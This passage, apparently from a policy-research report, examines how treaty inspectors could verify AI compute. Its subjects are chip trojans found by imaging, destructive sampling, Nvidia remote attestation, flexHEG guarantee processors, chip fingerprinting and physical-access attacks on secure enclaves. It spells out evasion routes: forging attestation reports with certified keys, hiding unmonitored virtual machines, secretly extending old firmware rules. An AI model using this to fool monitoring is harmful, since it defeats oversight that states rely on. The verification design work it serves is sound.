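| Area imaged (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Added cells found (2023) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found (2023) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
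| Replaced cells found (2026) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The first team achieved its perfect score against replacements chosen at random, but a competent attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found such pairs in all four cell libraries, the catalogues of standard cells that foundries give to designers. In most pairs, the two cells do opposite things, such as passing on a signal and inverting it. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one each. Sharper images of the vias would not distinguish the cells in these pairs. At 65 nm, the closest pair scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. Dorschel and colleagues then showed in simulation that a few such swaps could disable a small processor's access controls.

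The proposed remedy is for the designer to avoid the nine cell types in the 28 nm pairs. An attacker can still use them, but they will stand out because nothing legitimate on the chip resembles them. In a trial design, avoiding these cells increased the area by 0.013 per cent and power consumption by 0.022 per cent. The remedy requires an honest designer, or at least an agreement that obliges the designer to avoid the cells and lets others check.

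The method has two larger limits. First, Dorschel and colleagues consider only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, and they say no practical defence exists against a factory that can change anything. Second, imaging is slow for large chips. Just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours, and that covered only the lowest layer. At the same pace, one microscope would need more than three years to image that layer of a large AI processor, which measures about 800 square millimetres. The newest AI chips also have much finer features than 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, though they base this on only four libraries.

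All this favours old and simple chips, which is one reason designers of warhead-inspection equipment look for simple processors. A network tap or hashing device could use a 90 nm chip with a few hundred thousand cells, which a laboratory could image in days. Fully inspecting the accelerators themselves is a research project.

Other kinds of imaging leave the chip intact. X-rays can map the wiring in three dimensions, but the sharpest images require a particle accelerator. Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so it can show roughly where transistors are. That is enough to reveal a large addition, but not a swapped cell. Infrared imaging also needs a clear view of the chip's back, where a monitoring device might have a cover to protect against tampering.

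### Reference chips, split factories and open designs

A trojan draws a little power and may delay signals slightly. Inspectors can therefore measure a chip's power use, timing and radiation and compare them with those of a reference chip known to be clean. The comparison is quick and does not destroy the chip. But no two clean chips are exactly alike, and Sisejkovic and colleagues conclude that this variation hides small trojans.

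A clean reference chip is also hard to get. Inspectors could measure several chips and then take them apart to confirm that they match the layout, but this requires imaging, with the same problems as before. If the trojan is in the design, every copy has it, including the reference, so comparing measurements won't reveal it. The comparison works best when someone has altered only some of the chips.

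Split manufacturing is meant to prevent the attack by having one foundry make the transistors and another add the upper layers of wiring. The first foundry does not see the complete circuit, so it cannot easily tell which part to attack. Sisejkovic and colleagues group split manufacturing with other methods that limit what an attacker knows. These methods do little against crude sabotage, which requires no understanding of the circuit, and nothing against the designer, who knows all of it. Flashbots objects that techniques for hiding a design from the factory reassure the designer, who is not necessarily the party that has to trust the chip. If that party is a rival state, it would want to see more of the design.

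Designers can also arrange the layout to leave an attacker less room to insert a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even the best-optimised layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

Open designs address distrust of the designer more directly, because anyone can read the code. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that states could build trust in a chip by sharing its documents and source code, then reviewing each design decision with the other side's experts. Such a review could reveal a deliberate weakness or a mistake, but it cannot show that the factory made the chip they reviewed.

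To check that, inspectors need the layout, which depends on the foundry's process design kit, the confidential library of cells and rules for a particular factory process. Flashbots explains that designers who use a confidential kit are not allowed to publish their layouts. The most advanced open kit it could find was for a 130 nm process. Making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much, and the result may be five to ten times worse in speed or power. That might be acceptable for a simple monitoring device, but not for an AI accelerator. As a compromise, the foundry could show the layout to a small group of inspectors, who would check that it matches both the public netlist and the images. But if the foundry chooses the inspectors, the other side has to trust its choice.

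### A scheme that combines the checks

Baker and colleagues set out the fullest scheme for verification hardware. It has four steps:

1. The designer discloses the relevant parts of the design, either publicly or under confidentiality.
2. Inspectors confirm that the real chips match it. They strip and scan a random sample layer by layer, watch the manufacturing, or do both.
3. Experts search the design for weaknesses, using formal proofs, ordinary tests and simulated attacks.
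4. The parties deal with whatever the experts find.

In the second step, inspectors check that the scanned chip matches the claimed layout and that the layout corresponds to the claimed netlist, with no extra analogue parts. Chip companies already do both checks on a smaller scale when they investigate faults or patent disputes. Inspectors could instead rerun the design software to see whether it produces the same layout, but the software may give a different result each time, and running it on a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

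If the designer is also a suspect, matching the chip to the design is not enough, and the third step matters most. Inspectors also have to rule out a decoy, such as a well-known open-source root of trust that is correct in every detail but has no control over the rest of the circuit. The designer might also understate the chip's speed, which would leave room for undeclared work. Comparing the chip with known ones would give a rough check of its speed.

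Baker and colleagues propose dealing with the problem of scale by spending more money. A laboratory could strip many copies of a chip to different depths and scan all the layers at once with multi-beam microscopes. Scanning only the security module would take much less work, but it would leave the rest of the chip unexamined, so the parties would need other grounds for believing that the module actually controls the chip. Baker and colleagues describe several of these steps as technically ambitious and list matching a scanned chip to its design as an open research problem.

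### How many chips must inspectors destroy?

Stripping a chip destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a large batch is bad and the inspectors destroy *n* chips at random, the probability that they find at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Each chip is good with probability 1 − *f*, and the inspectors miss the problem only if all *n* are good.

| Share of bad chips | Chips to destroy for about a 95% chance |
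|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |

The number of chips to inspect is roughly three divided by *f*. Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s implies about $30,000 per chip, so 300 chips would cost $9 million and 3,000 would cost $90 million, excluding the cost of microscopes. Either sum is a small fraction of the price of a large data centre.

The formula holds if inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they recognise only half, they need to examine about twice as many chips. But misses are often systematic. If the attacker swapped in cells that look identical to the originals, inspectors will miss the swap on every chip, and a larger sample will not help.

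Sampling works well against a trojan in the design or the masks, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states because it affects a whole production run. Since every chip in the run carries the trojan, an inspector able to recognise it needs to examine only one. Sampling also suits a verifier who worries about hidden computing. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, one that misreports its work hides 0.001 per cent of the total. To hide 1 per cent, the prover needs about 1,000 altered chips, and a sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them.

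Destructive sampling fails when a single altered chip is enough to do the damage. The prover may fear one accelerator that leaks an encryption key, and the verifier may depend on one device that hashes all the traffic at the boundary. If only one of 100,000 chips is altered, inspectors who destroy 300 have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to destroy 95,000.

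For cheap monitoring devices, the parties can get around this by destroying most of what they buy. If a factory delivers eleven identical devices, the parties can pick one at random to install and take the other ten apart to examine under a microscope. A single altered device then has a 10 in 11 chance of being examined, and a covert adversary is unlikely to accept those odds. The random choice matters as much as the examination, because a manufacturer that knows which unit is going to which site can alter just that one. Flashbots proposes a similar lottery for larger batches, with chips assigned at random first to inspectors and then to buyers.

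### Which chips deserve the effort, and who should inspect them?

No state could afford to inspect every chip in a data centre this closely. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026), a survey from Oxford, considers threats from design through to manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. In compute verification, those would be the boundary device and the root of trust. Random sampling could be enough for ordinary accelerators, and the parties could avoid some of the problem by using designs that need no shared chip.

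Ilhan and colleagues also want neutral bodies to do the checking, and ways for companies to share data without revealing their secrets. This would help with foundries' reluctance to show their layouts to a customer's government, and their even greater reluctance to show them to a rival government. But a neutral laboratory would need its own row in the control table, because it could pass a bad chip or fail a good one. A second laboratory could do little to check the result, since the first would have taken the chip apart.

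Participants in a workshop on this problem did not manage to design a complete procedure. Their notes, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, suggest mixing in chips with known alterations to catch inspectors who don't look properly. But the manufacturer would have to make those chips, which would give it practice at altering chips and an excuse if an altered one were found. The notes also suggest doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount. Two rival states could do something similar in private, with technicians from both sides present from the moment the package is opened and sharing the same microscope.

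## Who controls a device's keys, firmware and rules after it is sold?

Even a chip that passes every inspection depends on its vendor after the sale. The vendor supplied the secret key that identifies the chip, and the vendor also signs the firmware, which may change many times during the chip's life. In the example of American chips in a Chinese data centre, the chips sign certificates that serve as evidence, and those certificates can be false even if every transistor matches the design.

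### A remote attestation, step by step

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The private key produces the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A remote attestation links several signatures, and different parties control different links. On Nvidia's chips, the process has seven steps:

1. *The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip.* Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on the H100. The manufacturer burns an identity key into the chip's fuses. The key is unique and permanent, and only one small processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia and its factory control this step.
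2. *The vendor certifies the key.* Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Further certificates connect this one to a root certificate, which Nvidia publishes. Whoever holds the root's private key controls this step.
3. *The chip measures its firmware.* At start-up, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes, called measurements. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia decides which versions exist, and the data centre's operator decides which to install.
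4. *The verifier requests a report.* The request contains a nonce, a random number for one-time use, so the operator cannot send back an old report. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements together. The operator can delay or refuse the request.
5. *The verifier checks the signature and certificates.* It can do this alone, with public information.
6. *The verifier compares the measurements with approved values.* Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls these "golden" measurements. Nvidia publishes them.
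7. *The verifier checks for revocation.* Nvidia runs the service that shows whether a certificate is still valid. By withdrawing one, it could make honest chips fail.

Nvidia controls or shares control of five of the seven steps. It also offers a cloud service that does the checking and returns a signed verdict. A verifier can instead run a checking program on its own computer, but the verifier still needs Nvidia's approved values. Using another company's service may not remove the dependence on Nvidia either. Intel's verification service checks the evidence from Intel's processor but forwards the evidence from the AI chip to Nvidia.

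The cloud service reduces confidentiality because Nvidia collects the internet address and unique identity of each chip that uses it. An American company would therefore learn which chips in the Chinese data centre were active, without breaking into any system.

Whoever publishes the approved values also explains why chips fail to match them. Nvidia has warned that a memory repair on some Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, changes their measurements, so genuine chips can fail attestation. It says these failures are not a security problem. A commercial customer can accept that explanation, but a treaty inspector with 200 failed reports would want independent confirmation.

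### Valid reports without a chip

Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can produce valid reports without having the chip. A forger who can certify keys generates a pair on an ordinary computer and signs a certificate for it. The forger then copies the approved measurements from the published list, adds the verifier's nonce and signs the result. The report passes because the verifier checks only signatures and lists.

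The danger is greatest when the vendor's own government is the prover. Suppose China is checking an American data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips. If the US government could compel or persuade Nvidia to help, they could issue 100,000 compliant reports from a single server while the real chips trained a forbidden model. A forged certificate leaves no physical trace, unlike a hardware trojan, which leaves one in every altered chip.

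Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial defence in which each party that observes the manufacturing publishes its own table of the devices' public keys, so that others can compare the tables. A key that the vendor created later would be missing from them. But the tables would not expose a stolen or copied key, and outsiders have no good way to confirm that neither the vendor nor the factory kept copies. Gloria Z concludes that the origin of the keys will always require trust, unless a chip derives its key from its own physical irregularities.

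### The cost of refusing updates

A prover who distrusts the vendor might freeze the firmware at a version its own experts have examined. This blocks hostile updates, but it also blocks security fixes. Gloria Z argues that once a vendor has fixed a flaw, verifiers should immediately treat every device on an earlier version as insecure. The verifier cannot tell whether a chip with old firmware has been compromised, so the prover's evidence loses value even if the prover did nothing wrong.

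Freezing the AI chip's firmware is also not enough, because Nvidia's protected mode works only with a general-purpose processor (CPU) that has its own protections, such as Intel's or AMD's. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers since 2022 on flaws in the Intel and AMD protections, which those companies have to fix with updates. The prover therefore has to decide whether to accept code from several foreign vendors.

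Some chips also block older firmware by comparing its version number with one in protected memory and rejecting anything lower. This prevents an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw, but it also prevents an owner from undoing an update they regret.

### What Nvidia's chips offer in late 2026

Nvidia calls its protected mode confidential computing. The mode encrypts data moving between the CPU and the AI chip and uses attestation to show that both are in a known state. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations of chips. Nvidia also supports this mode on the H20 and H800, which it designed for the Chinese market.

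The amount of hardware that can be protected together has grown quickly. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could protect only one chip at a time. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack with 72 AI chips and 36 CPUs, encrypts every link between them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has since gone into production.

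Nvidia built these protections to keep a customer's data safe from the company that hosts it. Under a treaty, the opponent is instead a state with its own laboratories and years of access to the machines. Gu and colleagues note that the protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks or an operator switching the machine off.

Most of the system is also closed. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, had to infer much of how it works from intercepted messages, patents and a conference talk. The patents and the talk differ on which of the chip's internal processors produces the attestation. A rival state's experts would probably start from the same limited evidence, unless Nvidia agreed to show them more.

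Even an accurate attestation covers less than a treaty needs. According to Nvidia, it is typically a one-time check at start-up, so it shows what was loaded but not everything that happened later. It may also cover only part of the machine. An operator can divide a server into several virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer. Gloria Z warns that the operator could show the verifier one compliant virtual machine and start a second, unmonitored one.

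A small gap of this kind matters in a large data centre. Gloria Z considers one with 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If 1 per cent of that capacity goes unreported, the hidden part performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second and would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in one draft treaty, in under four months.

### Open designs and reproducible builds

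OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, the component that secure boot and attestation depend on. Caliptra is intended for data-centre chips. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebook laptops.

Publishing a chip's design does not establish whether the factory followed it or who loads the keys. The design does not include the keys, which someone adds later. A manufacturer could therefore build an OpenTitan chip that matches the published design exactly and still keep a copy of its identity key, or set the chip to accept firmware from only one company.

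Readers may also miss a weakness in a design they can inspect. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American standard for generating random numbers.

A firmware measurement identifies a file but not what the file does. To learn that, the verifier needs the source code and a way to confirm that the file was compiled from it. A reproducible build makes this confirmation possible, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. A Chinese and an American laboratory could each compile the firmware, hash it and compare the hash with the one the chip reports.

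Full reproducibility is still unusual, according to Gloria Z, and developers often rely on a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions instead. Microsoft owns that service, so the control table would need a row for it, listed under US law.

A reproducible build also does not show that the source code is safe, or that the measurement covers everything that matters. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities. If the measurement leaves out a settings file, someone can change the program's behavior without changing its hash.

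### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal would take most of these powers away from the vendor. The British research funding agency ARIA commissioned the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* sets out the idea, and two companion reports cover the engineering and politics. The design consists of a guarantee processor, a secure enclosure, open firmware and an optional set of rules.

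The guarantee processor is a small separate processor that monitors the AI chip. In the most robust version, it sits on the path data takes into and out of the chip, so it does not have to rely on the chip's own reports. It also encrypts outgoing data, which lets it control which other chips can read the data and join the same job.

Petrie and Aarne explain how these processors could show that a model took fewer than a set number of operations to train. Each processor logs the operations its own chip has performed and sends the log with any data that goes to another chip. The receiving processor adds the new entries to its own log but keeps a separate count for each chip.

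A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations, a second adds 1,000, and the result returns to the first. Adding the returned total of 3,000 to the first chip's 2,000 would give 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000 operations. Keeping a separate count for each chip avoids the error, and even for a million chips the log takes only about 30 megabytes. The processors can then certify that the total is below the limit without revealing the total.

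A developer could still try to split one large training run into several and pass off the results of each as ordinary data for the next. To prevent this, the system would delay incoming data unless an auditor vouched for it. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take at least 30 months.

All this requires a fairly powerful processor. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. They estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power, and that encrypting only the slower route to the wider network would take 0.5 per cent. A guarantee processor with simpler tasks could be a simpler chip, but one that could do everything in the proposal would probably be hard to inspect, because the chips that inspectors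 can examine thoroughly are old and simple.

The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect an intrusion, a circuit wipes the secret keys and can destroy the chip. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it with a remote command. If the aim is only to verify past work, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

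Each bloc could build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, and would have good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie reject the same exchange for the guarantee processor, because its maker could hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

The firmware is open source, and the processor installs an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. The firmware may also contain rules that the chip enforces, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. At one extreme, the chip's owner alone sets the rules, and the device only helps the owner prove claims to others. At the other, a quorum of states sets them, and the owner cannot run anything the quorum has forbidden.

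Nobody has built the full system. Ansari warns that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. An alternative would spread 10,000 tiny licence-checking circuits across the AI chip, taking up less than 1 per cent of its area, but these circuits would not be in a sealed enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version inside the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, starting when the manufacturer begins work. They think it would be faster to use the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster and can be replaced by another company.

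### Forged updates and blocked updates

Aarne and Petrie start from a simple arrangement in which a small group of approvers, each a major state or bloc, must all sign every update. Each version expires after, say, three months, so that nobody can ignore new rules. If the approvers cannot agree on the next version, some of them can extend the life of the current one.

Under this arrangement, devices would reject a forged update because it would lack China's signature. The US government and a chip vendor could instead hide something in an update that looks harmless and ask China to sign it. Reproducible builds would help because China's experts could compile the source themselves and refuse to sign a file that did not match their result.

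The weak point comes earlier, during assembly, when somebody loads the approvers' public keys into each device. An assembler that replaced China's key with its own could later sign as if it were China. The parties would therefore need to watch this step and check a random sample of finished devices.

Blocked updates are a harder problem. If devices lock when their firmware expires, any approver can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case in which one state has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. It gains by blocking an update, because its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running.

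Extensions prevent a shutdown, but they can also let a state evade an update. If any one approver can extend the current version, a state could publicly sign a stricter update, secretly sign an extension of the old version, and keep using the old rules in some of its data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed.

Remote attestation could reveal the old version, but the state might claim that those chips were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

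Requiring a majority for extensions would stop one state from acting alone, but with only two approvers either one could again lock every device.

| Arrangement | Who must sign a forged update | What happens if one party blocks an update |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor alone signs updates | The vendor | If the vendor refuses, nobody gets the fix |
| All approvers sign, and devices lock at expiry | Every approver | Every device locks |
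| The same, but one approver can extend the old version | Every approver | Devices keep running without the fix, and a state can secretly keep the old rules |
| The same, but a majority must extend the old version | Every approver | Devices keep running if a majority agrees |
| All approvers sign, and expired devices can run only small jobs | Every approver | Large jobs stop |
| All approvers sign, and owners install updates when they like | Every approver | Devices keep running, and their certificates show the old version |

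The option with small jobs depends on a fallback version that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne admit that nobody could fix a security flaw in that version without the users' cooperation.

For a treaty that only requires verification, the last arrangement looks best. Petrie and Aarne say that voluntary updates are enough when a device merely certifies what it has done, because each certificate shows which version produced it. An owner who refuses an update can keep computing but cannot produce up-to-date evidence, and the other side can respond diplomatically. A known flaw would still weaken the evidence, but no foreign signer could stop the data centre. States take on the larger risk to availability only if they want the chips themselves to enforce the rules.

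### Identifying a chip without the vendor's key

Two studies from 2026 tried to identify individual AI chips by their physical differences, since no two chips are exactly alike. The program in Tee and Happel (2026), *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, makes a chip's many computing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and a long series of races gives a fingerprint.

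An operator could record a single fixed fingerprint and replay it, so the program starts from a number, called a seed, that changes the races and therefore the fingerprint. Before the sale, the verifier records each chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later it sends one of those seeds, which the operator has not seen before, and compares the answer with its records.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, making 480 runs. With eight runs on record for each chip and seed, a single new run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two new runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent. They have not shown that the method works on thousands of chips, or after years of use, transport and changes in temperature.

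The method removes the vendor's key but creates a new secret, the verifier's records of the correct answers. A thief who copied them could impersonate every chip. Preparing enough seeds for one check a week over five years would take about 100 minutes per chip, at eight runs per seed and about 2.9 seconds per run. Somebody has to supervise this before the sale, most likely at the factory.

Tee and Happel want to combine the fingerprint with the time a chip takes to respond, which limits how far away it can be. The long run weakens this limit, because an operator who made the program 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds. Light in a fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so allowing for the trip in both directions, the operator could move the chip almost 3,000 kilometres further away and still respond on time.

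Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each computing unit takes to reach different parts of the memory on five rented Nvidia chips, each a different model. On one chip, the timing pattern hardly changed during six hours at full load. Their program also distinguished two chips with 100 per cent accuracy, but these were different products with 170 and 188 computing units. They acknowledge that this does not show the method can tell apart two chips of the same model, and cite earlier research for that claim.

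They also tried to locate a chip by timing signals from 169 internet probes around the world. After discarding one impossible reading, they placed the chip within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tested.

A matching fingerprint shows that a particular chip was present and responded, but not what else the chip was doing. A chip could train a forbidden model all week and pause for three seconds to pass the test. Alpay and Alpay also do not try to prove that the firmware is genuine.

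Fingerprints could help catch an operator who has moved chips to a secret site and left others in their place. They would do little against forged certificates from an American data centre, because the chips there are real and the false claim is about the work they did.

### When the cryptography weakens

Every signature in these schemes depends on mathematics that might prove weaker than people thought. Quantum computers are the best-known threat, and Petrie and Aarne think progress in AI could plausibly bring them sooner.

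Anyone who knows how to work out a private key from the matching public key can forge reports and firmware, which otherwise only the vendor could do. They could also sign for every approver in a quorum, however independent the approvers are.

If a device's cryptography proves weak, how easily the owner can recover depends on where it is implemented. An update can replace an algorithm that runs in software, but not an identity key in the fuses or permanent start-up code that recognises only one type of signature. If that signature type is the weak one, an attacker can sign an update that passes the same check as the vendor's.

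A device can move to a stronger signature algorithm by creating a new key and signing it with the old one, but this is reliable only while the old signatures can't be forged. After that, attackers could use forged signatures to vouch for their own keys. Both sides could also keep dated hashes of past reports, so that nobody can later add forged reports to the archive undetected.

A quorum makes the change slower, because each approver needs a new key and all of them have to sign the update that installs the new keys. An approver who knows how to exploit the weakness has a reason to delay.

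New monitoring devices could avoid much of this by using post-quantum signatures from the start, as Petrie and Aarne recommended in 2025. These signatures are designed to withstand quantum computers. The devices' start-up code could also accept a second type of signature in case the first is broken. If a device's hardware accepts only a broken algorithm, a technician would have to visit and replace the device.

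## Who may enter, install and repair?

A monitoring device needs people around it throughout its working life, and all of them get close enough to alter it. Somebody installs it, others guard and inspect it, and a technician replaces it when it breaks or its cryptography becomes too weak.

### What physical access can undo

In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers independently used cheap equipment to defeat the protections on Intel and AMD server processors, including current models. KU Leuven, where some of them work, reported that limited physical access to a server is enough to bypass the protections of even the most advanced products. Some of the researchers produced false attestations that passed the standard checks. According to SecurityWeek, the latest of these attacks also breaks attestation by Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the server's processor.

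Neither company treated this as a flaw it had to fix. Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks, and that it would not list them in the public register of security flaws. It kept to that position in a second notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), after researchers extended their work to newer processors. AMD likewise ruled out any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks were out of scope. AMD also considered another attack that required physical access out of scope, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 as an extra precaution.

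The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to withstand. The companies' position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, because the provider's guards keep strangers away from the machines. Under a treaty, however, the guards work for the prover, the party whose compliance is being checked. Intel advises anyone relying on a chip to find out how well its site protects it, and suggests that the owner can demonstrate this, but under a treaty the owner is the prover.

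*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that the chip keeps data encrypted while it works, that the chip is running particular software, and that a known party has custody of the chip and protects it from tampering. Chip vendors provide evidence for the first two, and before 2025 many users assumed it covered custody as well.

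Intel has published a way to fill the gap, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls particular processors. The tools for this had not shipped when Intel's post appeared. In the example of a Chinese data centre under American monitoring, the Chinese operator would sign the statement, so it would give the United States little extra assurance. A guard force with members from both sides could sign instead, since its members would have watched the machines.

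### Everyone who touches the equipment

| Who | When they need access | Usual employer | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installers | Construction and every expansion | The prover's contractors | Leave a link without a tap, or fit an altered device |
| Operators | Every day | The prover | Move cables, swap machines, tamper over months |
| Guards | Day and night | The prover, unless the treaty creates a joint force | Let someone in, or ignore what they see |
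| Inspectors | Scheduled and surprise visits | The verifier | Plant a device, or remember secrets |
| Vendor engineers | Difficult faults and recalls | The vendor, perhaps under a third country's law | Fit altered parts or load firmware |
| Removal crews | After repairs and at the end of a machine's life | The prover's contractors, or the vendor | Divert working chips, or recover data from drives |

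Installers are unusually well placed to hide a link because a tap records only the link it sits on. If they leave one fibre untapped during construction, nobody may notice until someone traces every cable. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, notes that optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick and fits inside almost any solid object. It suggests putting a plate of tempered glass under each rack, because the glass would shatter if somebody drilled up from a tunnel.

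*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes the system is already installed and running. It leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Power matters because whoever supplies it can switch the taps off, and because power lines can also carry data. Both questions are safest to settle while the walls and floors are still open, when technicians from both sides could follow each cable together and sign the same map of the cables.

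The prover may want to keep vendor engineers out, but large clusters often need them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia chips. Five organisations, including Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage supplier, shared the cluster's monitoring data and traced a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Lablup thinks no single team could have isolated it.

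### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

The low-trust draft divides a site according to how the two sides check it.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Watched continuously | Who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch; suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers; the cables of the verifier's taps and sensors; the outer perimeter |
| Inspected at random | Non-digital parts that the design relies on, such as fibre splitters; the sensors that listen for hidden signals; who made each device; any seals |
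| Untrusted even after inspection | Any information-processing chip that the relying side did not make and assemble at home; any software that it neither wrote at home nor can formally verify |

The verifier's radio and sound sensors may send out only an alarm, so they can't leak the prover's secrets. Both sides check that the sensors work as specified.

The design in the last row leaves inspectors with much less to do. They only need to check that each chip belongs to the right side and sits in the right place with the right cables, not whether a foreign chip can be trusted. But the design depends heavily on guards and cameras. If nobody watches the taps for one night, inspecting the chips later cannot restore confidence, because the design never relied on such inspections. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that someone watches the whole facility, and do not try to solve that problem.

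Governments may find a constant foreign presence hard to accept. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off until remote monitoring matures. The notes also allow for less invasive methods at military and intelligence sites. A prover could exploit that exception by moving forbidden work to those sites.

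### Seals, cameras, enclosures, teams and spares

| Measure | What it can show | Who can rely on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Whether someone opened a unit after the sealing | Whoever keeps the record of the seal's pattern | Changes made before the sealing |
| Camera | Who touched which machine | Whoever controls the camera and its recordings | It contains chips and may film secrets |
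| Enclosure | Whether cables and signals can bypass the taps | Both sides, if both can test it | It needs doors, power and cooling |
| Mixed team | That nobody worked alone | Each side with a member present | More people see secrets |
| Laboratory examination of a removed part | What the part contains | The side whose laboratory examines it | It covers only the parts examined |

MIRI describes a seal of clear resin with reflective particles scattered through it. The auditors record where the particles lie, and to hide a cut, someone would have to put thousands of them back in the same places. The record belongs to one side, so the other side needs its own seal. MIRI adds that the resin reveals only tampering that happens after manufacture. The low-trust draft therefore never uses seals as the only layer of defence.

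Ownership is a similar problem for cameras, because China would distrust an American camera pointed at its machines and the United States would distrust the pictures from a Chinese one. Each side could run its own cameras on the same doorway and keep the recordings on site until there is a dispute.

An enclosure around a group of racks can block radio and sound and limits who can reach the machines. MIRI estimates that the enclosure, filters, jammers and sensors for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. But the enclosure needs doors for maintenance, and MIRI expects guards and inspections to cost more than the enclosure itself. Making the chips themselves resistant to tampering is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with hardware-security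 researchers, lists robust protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

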